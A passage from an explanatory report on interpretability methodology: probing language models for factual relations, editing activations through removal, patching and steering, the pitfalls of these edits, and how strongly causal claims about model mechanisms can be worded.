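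Both versions could reach perfect accuracy if they were wide enough. A linear readout recovered the answers almost perfectly from the trainable embeddings but only at chance level from the frozen ones, which could not contain any facts. It also did poorly on the frozen version's hidden states after attention. These results are direct evidence, at least for decoding objects, that a model can have the knowledge even when a linear readout scores low.

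The researchers used a swapped-mapping test to examine how the trainable version worked. They made up new random facts, calculated the subject embeddings that would encode them in the format the model had learned, and changed nothing else. The model got a substantial share of the new facts right without further training, so its MLP must have learned to pick out the requested answer from whatever the embedding contained. In the same test, the frozen version's accuracy was near chance.

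Models that were too narrow often gave the right subject's answer for a different relation. With 16 relations and vectors of 24 to 48 numbers, 78% to 84% of wrong answers were of this kind, compared with 0.37% by chance. That resembles the coexisting-relations mechanism, but the relations here almost always lead to different objects. The chance that one of the other 15 relations links the same subject to the same object is about 15/4,096, or 0.4%. The study varied the number of relations per subject and left the number of links per pair close to 1.

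Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) varied both answer-set size and connectedness in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, a study of memory capacity. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 and changed the number of entities and relations involved. For each combination, they searched for the narrowest one-layer model that could memorise every fact. The expected numbers of answers and links in the table were calculated for this report, assuming that each object was drawn at random from all the entities, as in the paper's main experiment. Links are counted in one direction only.

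| Relations | Entities | Expected answers per relation | Expected links per pair | Smallest width |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 9,216 | 5,826 | 1.00 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 3,072 | 1,942 | 1.00 | 15.3 |
| 16 | 576 | 364 | 1.03 | 38.0 |
| 32 | 288 | 182 | 1.11 | 44.0 |
| 64 | 144 | 91 | 1.44 | 46.3 |
| 96 | 96 | 61 | 1.99 | 45.0 |

Double links occur with large answer sets in the Wikidata relations but with small ones here, so the last row belongs in one of the two empty cells. The two properties still change together, but links per pair can't be the main reason for the greater width. The width rises from 6 to 38 while pairs have hardly more than one link each, and it falls slightly as links per pair increase from 1.44 to 1.99.

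Smaller answer sets probably aren't the reason either. In the main experiment, which always had three relations, the required width rose with the number of entities, from 6.7 for 120 entities to 19.0 for 16,640. The most likely cause is the number of relations each entity takes part in. Wikidata's connectedness count doesn't measure this, because it covers only links between two particular entities.

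Basareh and colleagues also tested symmetric relations, such as siblings, in which every fact appears in both directions. These resemble Wikidata's mirrored links. From 360 facts upwards, the models needed less width for symmetric facts than for random ones. The reversed links made the facts easier to store, so not every extra link is a burden on the model.

All of these widths are about memorising objects. A relation could be cheap to store and still hard for a linear probe to name.

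### Do small synthetic models resemble large ones?

These results may not apply to LLaMA. The models studied here have a single layer, each name is a single token, and the facts are random. Real relations are correlated (a person's mother is usually married to their father), and some facts occur far more often than others. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* lists several of these differences among its limitations.

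The results can also depend on training settings. The advantage for symmetric facts appeared only after an extensive search for good settings. When Basareh and colleagues tuned just the learning rate and batch size, symmetric and random facts needed the same width. Companies make different choices when training large models, so we can't infer from the small models whether LLaMA benefits from symmetry.

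Basareh and colleagues partly answered the objection by repeating their main experiment with the more modern OLMo-3 design. The required width again grew much more slowly than the number of facts, but at 6,240 facts it was 6.0, compared with 14.3 in the original experiment. They didn't repeat the experiment that varied the number of relations.

Another reply is to look for the same structure in large models. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* trained linear probes on three pretrained models using T-REx, a dataset that aligns Wikipedia text with Wikidata facts. The probes ranked the correct first token highest for 53% to 55% of the facts, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. So the information is linearly available in those models, but the swapped-mapping test, which showed how a model *uses* it, has been run only on the small ones. A more specific check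 would be whether LLaMA's wrong answers about a person are often that person's answers for other relations, which would suggest a similar kind of interference. The paper leaves this test to future work.

Small models can show that a mechanism is possible, and a single counterexample can refute a claim that it always operates. To estimate its importance in LLaMA, researchers would need to repeat the factorial experiment at several scales, for example in a one-layer model, a billion-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, and a larger model with continued pretraining. If a second link lowered recall by about 10 points in all three, it would be reasonable to expect a similar effect in LLaMA. If the effect shrank from 10 points in the smallest model to 1 point in the largest, it would explain very little of the original pattern.

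The resampling experiment runs on LLaMA itself, so it needs no such extrapolation. If double links clearly hurt the probe in small trained models but LLaMA's probe does equally well on Kant and Hoffmann, coexisting relations would be unlikely to explain the low precision of "mother" in LLaMA.

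## Intervene on the model's representations

Comparing Kant with Hoffmann varies the model's input and measures what a probe can extract, but it doesn't show whether the model itself uses the signal the probe reads. To test that, a researcher has to edit the activations, let the model finish its computation, and see whether its answer changes.

### Decodable information that a model doesn't use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a tiny network that makes the difference clear. It takes a number *x*, stores it in three activations, h = (x, 0, x), and computes

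output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

A probe can read *x* perfectly from h₁, but changing h₁ has no effect on the output.

Transformers have plenty of room for information that a probe can read but the model doesn't use. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 hidden activations, which a matrix converts into 768 numbers for the residual stream. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions therefore have no effect on the layer's output, but a probe on the hidden activations can use all of them.

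Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested whether probe scores predict what models can do. They trained three kinds of probe on 32 models to recover the grammatical structure of sentences, such as which noun is the subject of which verb. They then used BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, to check how often each model gave the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Across the models, the probes' scores explained almost none of the variation in BLiMP accuracy:

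| Probe | Slope | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal structural | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

Of BLiMP's 13 grammatical phenomena, only anaphor agreement (such as choosing between "himself" and "herself") had a significant relationship with any probe. Even that relationship may not reflect syntax, because a control probe trained only to recover how similar words are in meaning correlated strongly with accuracy on irregular word forms. On some of the hardest tests, Agarwal and colleagues also checked whether the probe found the one grammatical link that mattered. The probe and the model succeeded or failed together in only 40% to 60% of cases, compared with 50% for two coin tosses.

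These results show that a probe score is a poor guide to a model's performance, but they don't show that the models ignore syntax. With 32 models, the structural probe's result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.57, so a moderate relationship is still possible. Comparing models also can't show what information any one of them uses, so testing that requires an intervention.

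### Three ways to edit an activation

Let *h* be a hidden state and *u* a direction of length 1, such as a probe's weights for "child" after scaling. The dot product u · h is the component of the state along that direction. The three basic edits are

removal: h′ = h − (u · h) u

patching: h′ = h + (u · h_donor − u · h) u

steering: h′ = h + αu

For example, take h = (3, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8):

| Edit | New state | Component along *u* |
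|---|---|---:|
| None | (3, 1) | 2.6 |
| Removal | (1.44, −1.08) | 0 |
| Patching, from a donor with a component of 1 | (2.04, −0.28) | 1 |
| Steering, with α = 2 | (4.2, 2.6) | 4.6 |

Removal sets the component along *u* to zero for every input, so inputs no longer differ along *u*. The relation may still be decodable along another direction, so iterative nullspace projection (INLP) repeatedly trains a new probe on the remaining representation and removes that probe's direction too.

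Patching copies the component from a run on another input, the donor. Researchers can also replace the whole state, as Niwa and colleagues did with their pairs of years. Steering adds the same amount to every state, so researchers can increase the strength α gradually, but a large α may produce states that no real input would.

### Applying the edits to the overlap explanation

Popovič and Färber suggest that a competing relation may lower the probe's precision even when the model still gives the right object. A researcher could test this by removing the direction for "child" from the model's representations of "mother" sentences, then checking both the probe's precision and the model's answer.

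The edit has to come before the activations that the probe uses. If we edit those activations directly, we can calculate the change in the probe's scores from its weights, and we learn nothing about the model. Popovič and Färber's probe takes inputs from heads in many layers, so one option is to remove "child" from the residual stream at an early layer and use only later heads for the probe.

Researchers should measure the model's answer by the probability it gives the full name of the correct object, across all sentences. Keeping only the sentences the model already completes correctly would leave little room for improvement.

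The effect of the edit also depends on which sentences the probe has to reject. Suppose a yes-or-no probe reads along the "mother" direction in the two-relation geometry with a cosine of 0.8, and its threshold is reset after the edit. Removing "child" lowers the probe's error from 42% to 27% when the alternative is a "child" sentence, but raises it from 16% to 27% when the alternative is unrelated. An improvement should therefore appear mainly as fewer confusions between "mother" and "child".

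| | Model's answer improves | Model's answer does not improve |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe precision improves** | The competing signal interferes with both the probe and the model. | The competing signal confuses the probe but not the model, as the overlap explanation predicts. |
| **Probe precision does not improve** | The competing signal interferes with recall, but the probe's errors have another cause. | There is no such interference, or the edit failed. |

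If the model's answer in the top right cell gets worse rather than staying the same, the model was probably using something in the "child" direction, perhaps the information that the missing name belongs to a relative.

An improvement in precision would also suggest that the probe had not learned to discount "child" by itself. Removing a direction adds no information, and a linear probe with enough training data could learn to do this without the intervention. Five training sentences per relation may be too few.

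Patching suits the comparison between Kant, who died in his birthplace, and Hoffmann, who didn't. The researcher copies the "place of death" component from Hoffmann's sentence into Kant's. If a second relation lowers recall, the probe should now recognise "place of birth" as often for Kant as for Hoffmann, and the model should still answer "Königsberg". The reverse patch should lower recall for Hoffmann. General damage to the activations could explain lower recall for Hoffmann but not higher recall for Kant.

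We can use steering to compare how much interference the probe and the model tolerate. Suppose adding "place of death" to Hoffmann's state changes the probe's label at α = 2 but changes the model's answer only at α = 8. The model would then be more robust than the probe. This would explain errors on ordinary sentences only if the natural difference between people like Kant and people like Hoffmann were also around 2.

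### Recombining two relations

Rohweder and colleagues, whose correlational results came up earlier, also ran an intervention on LREs. They paired the constant, *b*, of one relation's LRE with the subject term, βWs, of another's:

β W_largest-city s + b_capital

For Australia, the question is whether this gives "Canberra", "Sydney" or neither. They used 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, all of which the model answered correctly for both relations. They also tested 24 athletes, with the relations "sport" and "position". The table gives the number of correct answers for the relation that supplied the constant:

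| Source of the subject term | Capital (of 22) | Largest city (of 22) | Position (of 24) | Sport (of 24) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Same relation | 12 | 12 | 19 | 22 |
| Paired relation | 12 | 8 | 21 | 21 |
| Neutral prompt, "{} is known for" | 7 | 4 | 18 | 21 |
| Prompt about the country's currency | 6 | 5 | – | – |
| None (constant alone) | 0 | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| Wrong donor (another subject, neutral prompt) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

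Combining the "capital" constant with the largest-city subject term produced 12 capitals, as many as combining it with its own subject term. The constant alone produced none, so the answer must depend on the combination. A subject term from the wrong country also produced none, so the term has to come from the right country.

The other results are weaker. The "largest city" constant gave a third fewer correct answers when the subject term came from "capital", and subject terms from less related prompts did even worse. For athletes, the constant alone gave 6 or 7 correct answers, probably because some sports and positions are good guesses for any athlete. When Rohweder and colleagues recalculated the constants from 500 random sets of other subjects, the paired subject term gave an average of 9.7 correct capitals and the original one gave 10.7, so the tie at 12 was partly luck. They had also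 chosen β = 3 after looking at an earlier version of the experiment, which used the same athletes and 7 of the 22 countries.

"Mother" and "father" would have been the strongest test, because they share 748 subjects and both have people as answers. But their LREs almost never produced the right name, so there was nothing to recombine and the experiment provides no evidence about the family relations.

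It also recombines parts of a fitted approximation rather than activations in the running model. The LREs reproduced only 12 of the 22 answers the model got right, and the model may divide the computation differently. Chughtai and colleagues found a partly similar result in a running model. For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the attention head that contributed most from the relation ranked soccer, tennis and football above basketball, and such heads behaved similarly for other subjects.

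If a model combines a general signal for the relation with a subject state that holds several answers, it could keep a person's relations together and still select the right object. This would make the overlap explanation more plausible, but it wouldn't show that overlap causes the probe's errors.

### Removal can take other features with it

A probe for "child" may also respond to features that merely go together with "child", and removing its direction then removes those too. Suppose each state has two numbers. The first is a family feature that the model uses, and the second is positive exactly when the relation is "child":

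- "child" sentences: (1, 1) and (−1, 3)
- other sentences: (−1, −1) and (1, −3)

The second number alone is enough to label every sentence. But a probe trained to maximize the gap between the classes will give both numbers equal weight, because every sentence is then at least 1.41 from the boundary instead of 1. Removing the probe's direction turns both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) into (0, 0), so the model can no longer use the family feature to distinguish the two sentences.

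Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved a general version of this result for probes with the widest margin. They also tested INLP on classifiers trained not to use the property being removed. One classifier predicted whether one sentence contradicted another, and INLP removed information about whether negation words such as "never" were present. Since the classifier didn't use negation, its accuracy should have stayed the same, but it eventually fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data given to INLP.

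Under amnesic probing, the removal method that Elazar and colleagues used on parts of speech, such a fall would count as evidence that the classifier used negation. Stopping INLP early doesn't solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues tested this on a synthetic dataset where the two labels agreed 80% of the time. The classifier had originally ignored the property, but at the point where accuracy first dropped, changing the property changed the classifier's output probability by about 25 percentage points.

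The best protection is to break the correlation before training the probe. For example, a probe that has to distinguish "child" from "mother" and "spouse" can't rely on the family topic, as it could if it only had to distinguish "child" from "constellation".

### Edits that do too little or too much

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) measured both kinds of failure in BERT, using sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", where the missing verb must agree with "boy", not "keys". Each edit targeted the subject's number (singular or plural) and was supposed to leave the other noun's number unchanged. Separate validation probes then read both properties from the edited state.

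Completeness is how closely the probe's output for the target property matches the intended result. For a removal, the intended result is equal probability for each of the *k* possible values:

completeness = 1 − k/(k − 1) × distance from equal probabilities

If the validation probe still gives "singular" a probability of 80%, the distance is 0.3 and completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. Selectivity is 1 minus the change in the probe's output for the *other* property, as a share of the largest possible change. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two. In BERT's final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting, the scores included:

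| Method | Operation | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AlterRep | Moves the state to the other side of linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Changes the state until a nonlinear probe switches its answer | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Removes the directions of linear probes | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes a small subspace | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

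AlterRep and INLP used the same linear probes, so their results differ because INLP removes a property and AlterRep replaces its value. Canby and colleagues conclude that the most serious criticisms of causal probing apply mainly to removal, not replacement. But no method was reliable in every layer. FGSM and two similar methods did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did best in layers 10 to 12.

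In Canby and colleagues' tests, INLP's main fault was that it left the target property in place, whereas Kumar and colleagues found that it destroyed other features. The number of removal steps may explain the difference, since Canby and colleagues report the setting with the best balance and Kumar and colleagues continued until little was left.

The low completeness may also come partly from the validation probes. An English noun such as "boy" is either singular or plural, so the probes' training data included no states without grammatical number. This is less of a problem for relations, because most sentences do not express "child". A researcher can use sentences without the relation as donors and patch in their "child" component instead of setting it to zero. But the evidence for preferring replacement to removal comes from one small model and one grammatical task, so completeness and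 selectivity are worth measuring again for relations.

### The dispute over dormant paths

Patching along one direction can change the answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. In the tiny network with h = (x, 0, x), the second activation is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 but would affect the output if something changed it. Suppose we patch from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch used the irrelevant first activation to switch on the dormant second one, so getting 5 doesn't show that the patch found where the network stores x.

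Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John hands someone a bottle of milk, the model correctly names Mary as the recipient. They trained a direction in the eighth layer's MLP so that patching along it would make the model respond as if the names had come in the opposite order. The patch removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name, but patching the whole MLP made the preference 8% stronger. When they kept only the part of the direction that can affect the MLP's output, the patch removed 13.5%.

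Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that good directions also fail this last test. The third activation in the tiny network does carry *x* to the output, but patching from 5 into 1 along only the part of its direction that can affect the output gives 1.8 instead of 5, so this direction would also count as an illusion. They also considered the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because the patch changed the model's actual choice of name in at most 4.2% of cases. They called such effects "a simple fact about the geometry of representations".

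The first objection is correct about the test, and Makelov and colleagues had already noted that the labels "dormant" and "disconnected" are artificial in the tiny network. They had also argued, on the second, that several components usually share a task, so a consistent shift of nearly half the preference is large for a single component. Neither objection explains why intervening on one direction had a large effect when intervening on the whole MLP did not shift the preference as intended.

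Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, provide an explanation. Let Δ be the difference between the donor's state and the original, and let *w* be the gradient of the output, which gives the effect of a small change in each activation. To a first approximation, patching along a direction *d* has the effect

effect of *d* = (w · d)(d · Δ)

and the effects of directions at right angles add up to the effect of the whole state. Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1), so the donor differs only in a number that doesn't affect the output. Patching the whole state has no effect. Patching along (1, 1)/√2 has an effect of 0.5, and patching along (1, −1)/√2 has an effect of −0.5. Choosing only the first direction hides the second, which cancels it.

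Training a direction to have a large effect favours this kind of choice. In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's examples, a trained direction in Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the answer three times as far as the whole state did. Across fourteen models, changing only the training objective removed most of the excess in the last state before the output. The new objective rewarded matching the effect of the whole input instead of producing a larger effect.

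A probe's direction is less exposed to this problem, because the probe isn't trained to change the model's answer. Patching the whole state is still a useful comparison, and a direction with a much larger effect than the whole state should raise suspicion. But a similar effect doesn't prove that the direction is right. In the tiny network, patching the whole state and patching through the dormant path both give 5.

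### Other components can compensate

An edit can also seem to have no effect even though the model normally uses the edited component. A 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues, cited by Makelov and colleagues, found that normally inactive later components can take over when a researcher disables an earlier one. The second set of layers that Hochman and colleagues found for most facts could also hide an edit's effect.

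Suppose the "child" signal normally lowers the score of the correct mother by 3 points. Removing it should raise the score by 3, but if a later head then restores 2.5 points of the interference, the score rises by only 0.5. The researcher would probably record this experiment under "does not improve".

Researchers can look for compensation by repeating the edit while holding the later components at their values from the unedited run. In this example, the score would then rise by the full 3 points. Tanyel and Ayvaz use a version of this method, freezing the attention weights to find out how much of an effect depends on changes in attention. It makes sense to report both the frozen and ordinary runs, because the frozen run measures the signal's direct contribution, while the ordinary run also includes the later components' responses to the edit.

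### Controls to run

Any large enough change to the activations will affect the model, so the first control moves each state exactly as far as the real edit did, but in a random direction. Just removing the state's component along a random direction would be too small a change. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, that component is typically about 1/64 of the state's length, while the component along "child" may be much larger. If "child" were no better than a random direction, removing it would have a 1% chance of helping the probe more than all of 99 random edits do.

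The control for patching is a donor that should not help. Copying Hoffmann's "place of death" component into Kant's sentence should raise recall, but copying it from another person who, like Kant, was born and died in the same city should not. If both donors help equally, the improvement doesn't come from removing the second relation.

The third control is to test the edited model on unrelated tasks, such as naming a star's constellation or choosing the grammatical sentence in each BLiMP pair. Removing "child" should barely change accuracy on these tasks. Kumar and colleagues similarly recommend testing removal methods on a classifier known not to use the property. If the edit lowers accuracy on constellations as much as on mothers, the drop for mothers is not evidence that the model uses "child" to recall them.

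## State a claim no stronger than the evidence

"Entity connectedness lowers probe precision" is too strong a summary of the sixteen-relation study. "Lowers" implies a causal effect, and without qualification the sentence covers every relation, model and probe. How much of it a researcher can claim depends on which of the analyses and experiments they have carried out.

### Five wordings for one claim

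The first two rows below use the real results for LLaMA-3.1 8B. The other rows use invented results from a retrained model, in which a coin toss decided whether each invented person died in their birth city.

| Evidence | Quantity estimated | Wording it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Raw correlation | Rank correlation between connectedness and precision | "Across these sixteen relations, precision was lower where entities had more Wikidata links (ρ = −0.84)." |
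| Adjusted correlation | The same correlation with answer-set size held fixed | "With answer-set size held fixed, the correlation was −0.34 (95% interval −0.72 to 0.21)." |
| Data intervention | Average change in recall when a person gets a second link to their birth city | "A second link lowered recall for 'place of birth' by 10 points in this model." |
| Representation intervention | Average change in recall when a donor's "place of death" component replaces the original | "Replacing this component raised recall by 7 points for people with two links." |
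| Agreement between the two interventions | Share of the second link's effect that the replacement removes | "A second link lowered recall, and about 7 of the 10 points depended on the 'place of death' component." |

The claim that the raw correlation holds across the sixteen relations depends on little besides correct counts. A recount that left out mirrored links could overturn it. Extending the claim to other relations also depends on these sixteen being typical, and a correlation near zero in the next fifty would be evidence against that.

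The correlation adjusted for answer-set size could be interpreted as a causal effect only if that adjustment blocked every backdoor path and answer-set size were measured without error. If adjusting for another variable removed the correlation, that would undermine the causal interpretation. The correlation already disappears when the three family relations are excluded.

The data intervention justifies the verb "lowered" because the researcher chose at random who got the second link. Comparing the real Kant with the real Hoffmann would justify only "was lower for". The causal claim assumes that the added text changed nothing else, but adding text about a death also increases how often the person and the city appear together. To check whether this matters, the researcher could give other invented people extra text that names them and their birth city without relating the two. If recall fell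 by 10 points for them as well, the second link would not be the cause.

The claim for the representation intervention doesn't name links as a cause, because the researcher edited a vector and not a fact. The claim assumes that the component carries only the place of death, so it would fail if the control donor, who should not help, raised recall just as much. Méloux and colleagues point out that the average effect of such an edit is well defined, but the claim that the mechanism is located in the edited component is not, since redundant components may perform the same function.

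Agreement between the two interventions supports an explanation if both used the same model and the same people. Both interventions also used the same probe, so the researcher should repeat them with new probes. The explanation would fail if the replacement raised recall by 7 points for people with only one link, because they have no second relation to remove. Even if the explanation passed this test, it would cover only one relation, and by the earlier calculation a general claim would need tests on about eight.

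### Verbs that claim too much

Joshi and colleagues used Pearl's three levels (association, intervention and counterfactual) to compare the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. For 53.5% of the claims, a reader could take the wording as a stronger causal claim than the method supports. A typical example is a probing result reported as the model "encoding" a property. The rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space probably doesn't explain it.

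The exact figure is uncertain. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 did the main coding, with some human checks. When seven models repeated the task under standard conditions, their rates ranged from 34% to 66%. The coding also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". The paper also classifies "encodes" inconsistently, as a counterfactual claim in the codebook but as an association in the checklist for authors. The phrase "a linear probe can decode X" avoids this ambiguity.

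Popovič and Färber mostly write "correlates" and "predicts", which fits their evidence. But the heading above these results, "What Affects Classification Accuracy?", is a causal question that can't be answered from the correlations.

### An audit of unstated assumptions

Besides choosing careful verbs, a paper should tell the reader what its causal claims rest on. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) checked whether ten papers stated their identification assumptions, the conditions under which their causal conclusions follow. None had a section on these assumptions, six discussed them partly, and four did not state them at all.

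Eight of the ten papers also used a validation metric in place of the assumptions, five wholly and three partly. In the invented example, the validation metric is the 7-point rise in recall, which measures what changed after the edit. Concluding that "place of death" was responsible requires the further assumption that the edit changed nothing else. The two papers that kept metric and assumption separate, by Makelov and colleagues and by Canby and colleagues, were written mainly to expose failures of this kind.

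Lin and Liu then had two people code thirty papers. The coders again found no section on identification assumptions, and they counted 19 or 26 papers with a substituted metric, depending on how disagreements were resolved. The absence of such sections is weaker evidence than it seems, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details and could not have seen a section in the main text. They agreed 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, compared with about 42% expected by chance (κ = 0.26).

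The better evidence therefore comes from the ten papers whose main text was searched, but Lin and Liu chose those papers deliberately, and only one person coded them. Even in a random sample, finding no such section in ten papers would be compatible with up to 26% of all papers having one. The audit shows a gap in some well-known papers but doesn't establish how common it is.

### The disclosure rule, applied to the sixteen relations

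Lin and Liu propose five requirements:

1. The abstract says whether the paper claims a cause or an association.
2. If it claims a cause, it names the strategy that supports the claim, such as activation patching.
3. A numbered section lists the assumptions, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, the paper offers a test, a sensitivity analysis or a result that would count against it.
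5. The paper explains how its conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

One objection is that authors would fill such a section with boilerplate. Lin and Liu reply that reviewers should check its substance. The fourth requirement probably helps most here, because it is hard to name a result that would refute an assumption without thinking about that assumption.

Popovič and Färber's abstract reports "clear correlations", so it meets the first requirement, and the other four don't apply to the results on connectedness. They do apply to the conclusion that typical words are not the main driver of the probe's decisions, because that is a claim about causes. A disclosure for it could read:

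- **Strategy:** We trace each decision back to individual tokens, without changing the text.
- **Assumption 1:** A word's TokenScore approximates the effect of removing the word. We could test this by removing high-scoring words and running the model again.
- **Assumption 2:** The words that act as shortcuts are those typical of a relation's five training sentences. A probe that learned from "bridge" and also responded to "viaduct" would count against this.
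- **If either fails:** The correlation with lexical similarity stands, but words may explain more of it than we report.

### Dead salmon and random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, by Méloux and colleagues, takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found brain regions that predicted the emotional situations, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests.

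Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has a deeper version of this problem, because its evidence often fits more than one explanation. They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. The researcher first specifies which questions the explanation must answer, which explanations are candidates and how to measure error, then reports the candidate with the lowest error and any others that the data can't rule out. For the sixteen relations, the questions could be how precision changes with the wording, the labels or the number of links. No one has measured those changes for this probe, so such a report would still include most of the mechanisms listed earlier.

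They also turn the comparison with random networks into a formal test. The researcher applies the same method to several copies of the model with random weights, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random copies)

With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so the trained model has to beat all of them to pass at the 5% level. Probes at every layer of BERT classified the sentiment of film reviews better than guessing would, but no layer was distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. In the small model Pythia-160M, the final layers passed on a test of where places are located, even though the random copies kept the trained word embeddings.

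The score for connectedness would be the strength of its correlation with precision. If 3 of 20 randomised copies of LLaMA gave a correlation of −0.84 or stronger, the p-value would be 4/21, or 0.19, and there would be no good reason to attribute the correlation to anything LLaMA had learned. Keeping the trained word embeddings in the copies would make the test stricter, because the probe could still recognise words. Méloux and colleagues call ruling out random computation "a very low bar". Even if a correlation passed the test, weak recognition, coexisting relations or pretraining frequency could still explain it.

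### Certifying the effect of an intervention

Intervention effects need error bars too, and the usual ones are invalid if researchers watch the results come in and stop when they look good. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) offers a method that accounts for this. The researcher first declares the inputs and interventions over which to average the effect. In the patching experiment, the inputs could be sentences about people with two links, and the interventions could use donors drawn at random from a fixed list.

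For scores between 0 and 1 and a number of runs *n* fixed in advance, a 95% interval can extend this far on either side of the average:

√( ln(2 / 0.05) / (2n) )

With 2,000 runs, that is 3.0 percentage points. To let the researcher check after every run, Asiaee replaces the 0.05 with 0.05 × 6 / (π²n²). These smaller error rates add up to 0.05 over all possible values of *n*, so the researcher can stop at any time. This widens the interval to 7.0 points at 2,000 runs. A more complex method, which adapts to how much the scores vary, reduced this to about 0.5 points in Asiaee's tests on GPT-2 Small. The reduction would probably be smaller for the probe, because right-or-wrong outcomes with recall around 75% vary much more.

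Researchers can also test likely failures more often without biasing the average, provided they weight the results to compensate. If they test one kind of donor four times as often as they declared, they give each of those results a quarter of the weight.

The GPT-2 tests restored the activations of selected attention heads on the task about Mary and John. Restoring 13 heads recovered 97.2% of the model's normal preference on average, and restoring only three recovered 96.4%. The method certified both scores as above 95%, after 357 runs for the larger set and 840 for the smaller. Because both sets passed, a certified score doesn't make either one *the* circuit for the task.

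The result also depends on which interventions were declared. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, one compressed version gave the same answer as the original 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. Asiaee says that the method solves estimation, not identification. Even a very narrow interval around the 7-point effect would not rule out that the patch moved something other than "place of death".

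### When a correlation is enough

Some researchers think this concern with mechanisms is often unnecessary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes a pragmatic approach whose supporters argue that research can have a significant impact without full mechanistic understanding. Popovič and Färber likewise suggest using their correlations to predict how well a probe will perform on new relations.

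In a new calculation from the published table, a straight line fitted to fifteen relations predicts the precision of the sixteenth from the logarithm of its answer-set size. Leaving out each relation in turn gives an average error of 9.7 percentage points, compared with 17.5 for guessing the mean of the other fifteen. Someone deciding which new relations need extra labelled sentences could use these predictions without knowing why they work, as long as the new relations, sentences and probe resemble the old ones.

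The forecast can't separate the "mother" sentences the probe will get wrong from those it will get right, because they all have the same answer-set size. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) reports a similar limit in predictors of whether a program is correct. These predictors transferred fairly well from one benchmark to another, largely because they identified problems on which the model tends to fail. They were worse at ranking different attempts at the same problem.

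Forecasts also become unreliable when the data shift. For "mother", the line predicts a precision of 59%, but the real figure is 44%. Removing "child" and "spouse" from the test could raise the real figure a lot, but the forecast would stay at 59%. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports a shift in practice. Probes trained on short prompts generalised poorly to long ones, and the team had to redesign how the probes combine information across tokens. The work still informed probes that Google DeepMind uses to detect misuse for cyberattacks, which shows that a probe can be useful without an account of the mechanism. Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a test carries over to real use only if the test rules out explanations that would pass it but fail in use.

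Causal information may help with such shifts, but the evidence is mixed. Campos and colleagues also predicted whether a model's verdict on a program was right. They used patching to find a subspace that controls the verdict, then trained a probe on that subspace. When the programming language changed, this probe was the best predictor for Qwen3-Coder-30B. Its AUROC (the chance of ranking a right verdict above a wrong one) was on average 0.04 higher than the best non-causal method's. The advantage did not hold consistently for gpt-oss-20b or when the benchmark changed.

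A correlation is least useful to someone who wants to act on the supposed cause. Deleting 370,000 of the 371,609 mothers from Wikidata would raise the predicted precision for "mother" from 59% to about 85%, but the actual precision would still be 44%, because neither LLaMA nor the probe's sentences would have changed.
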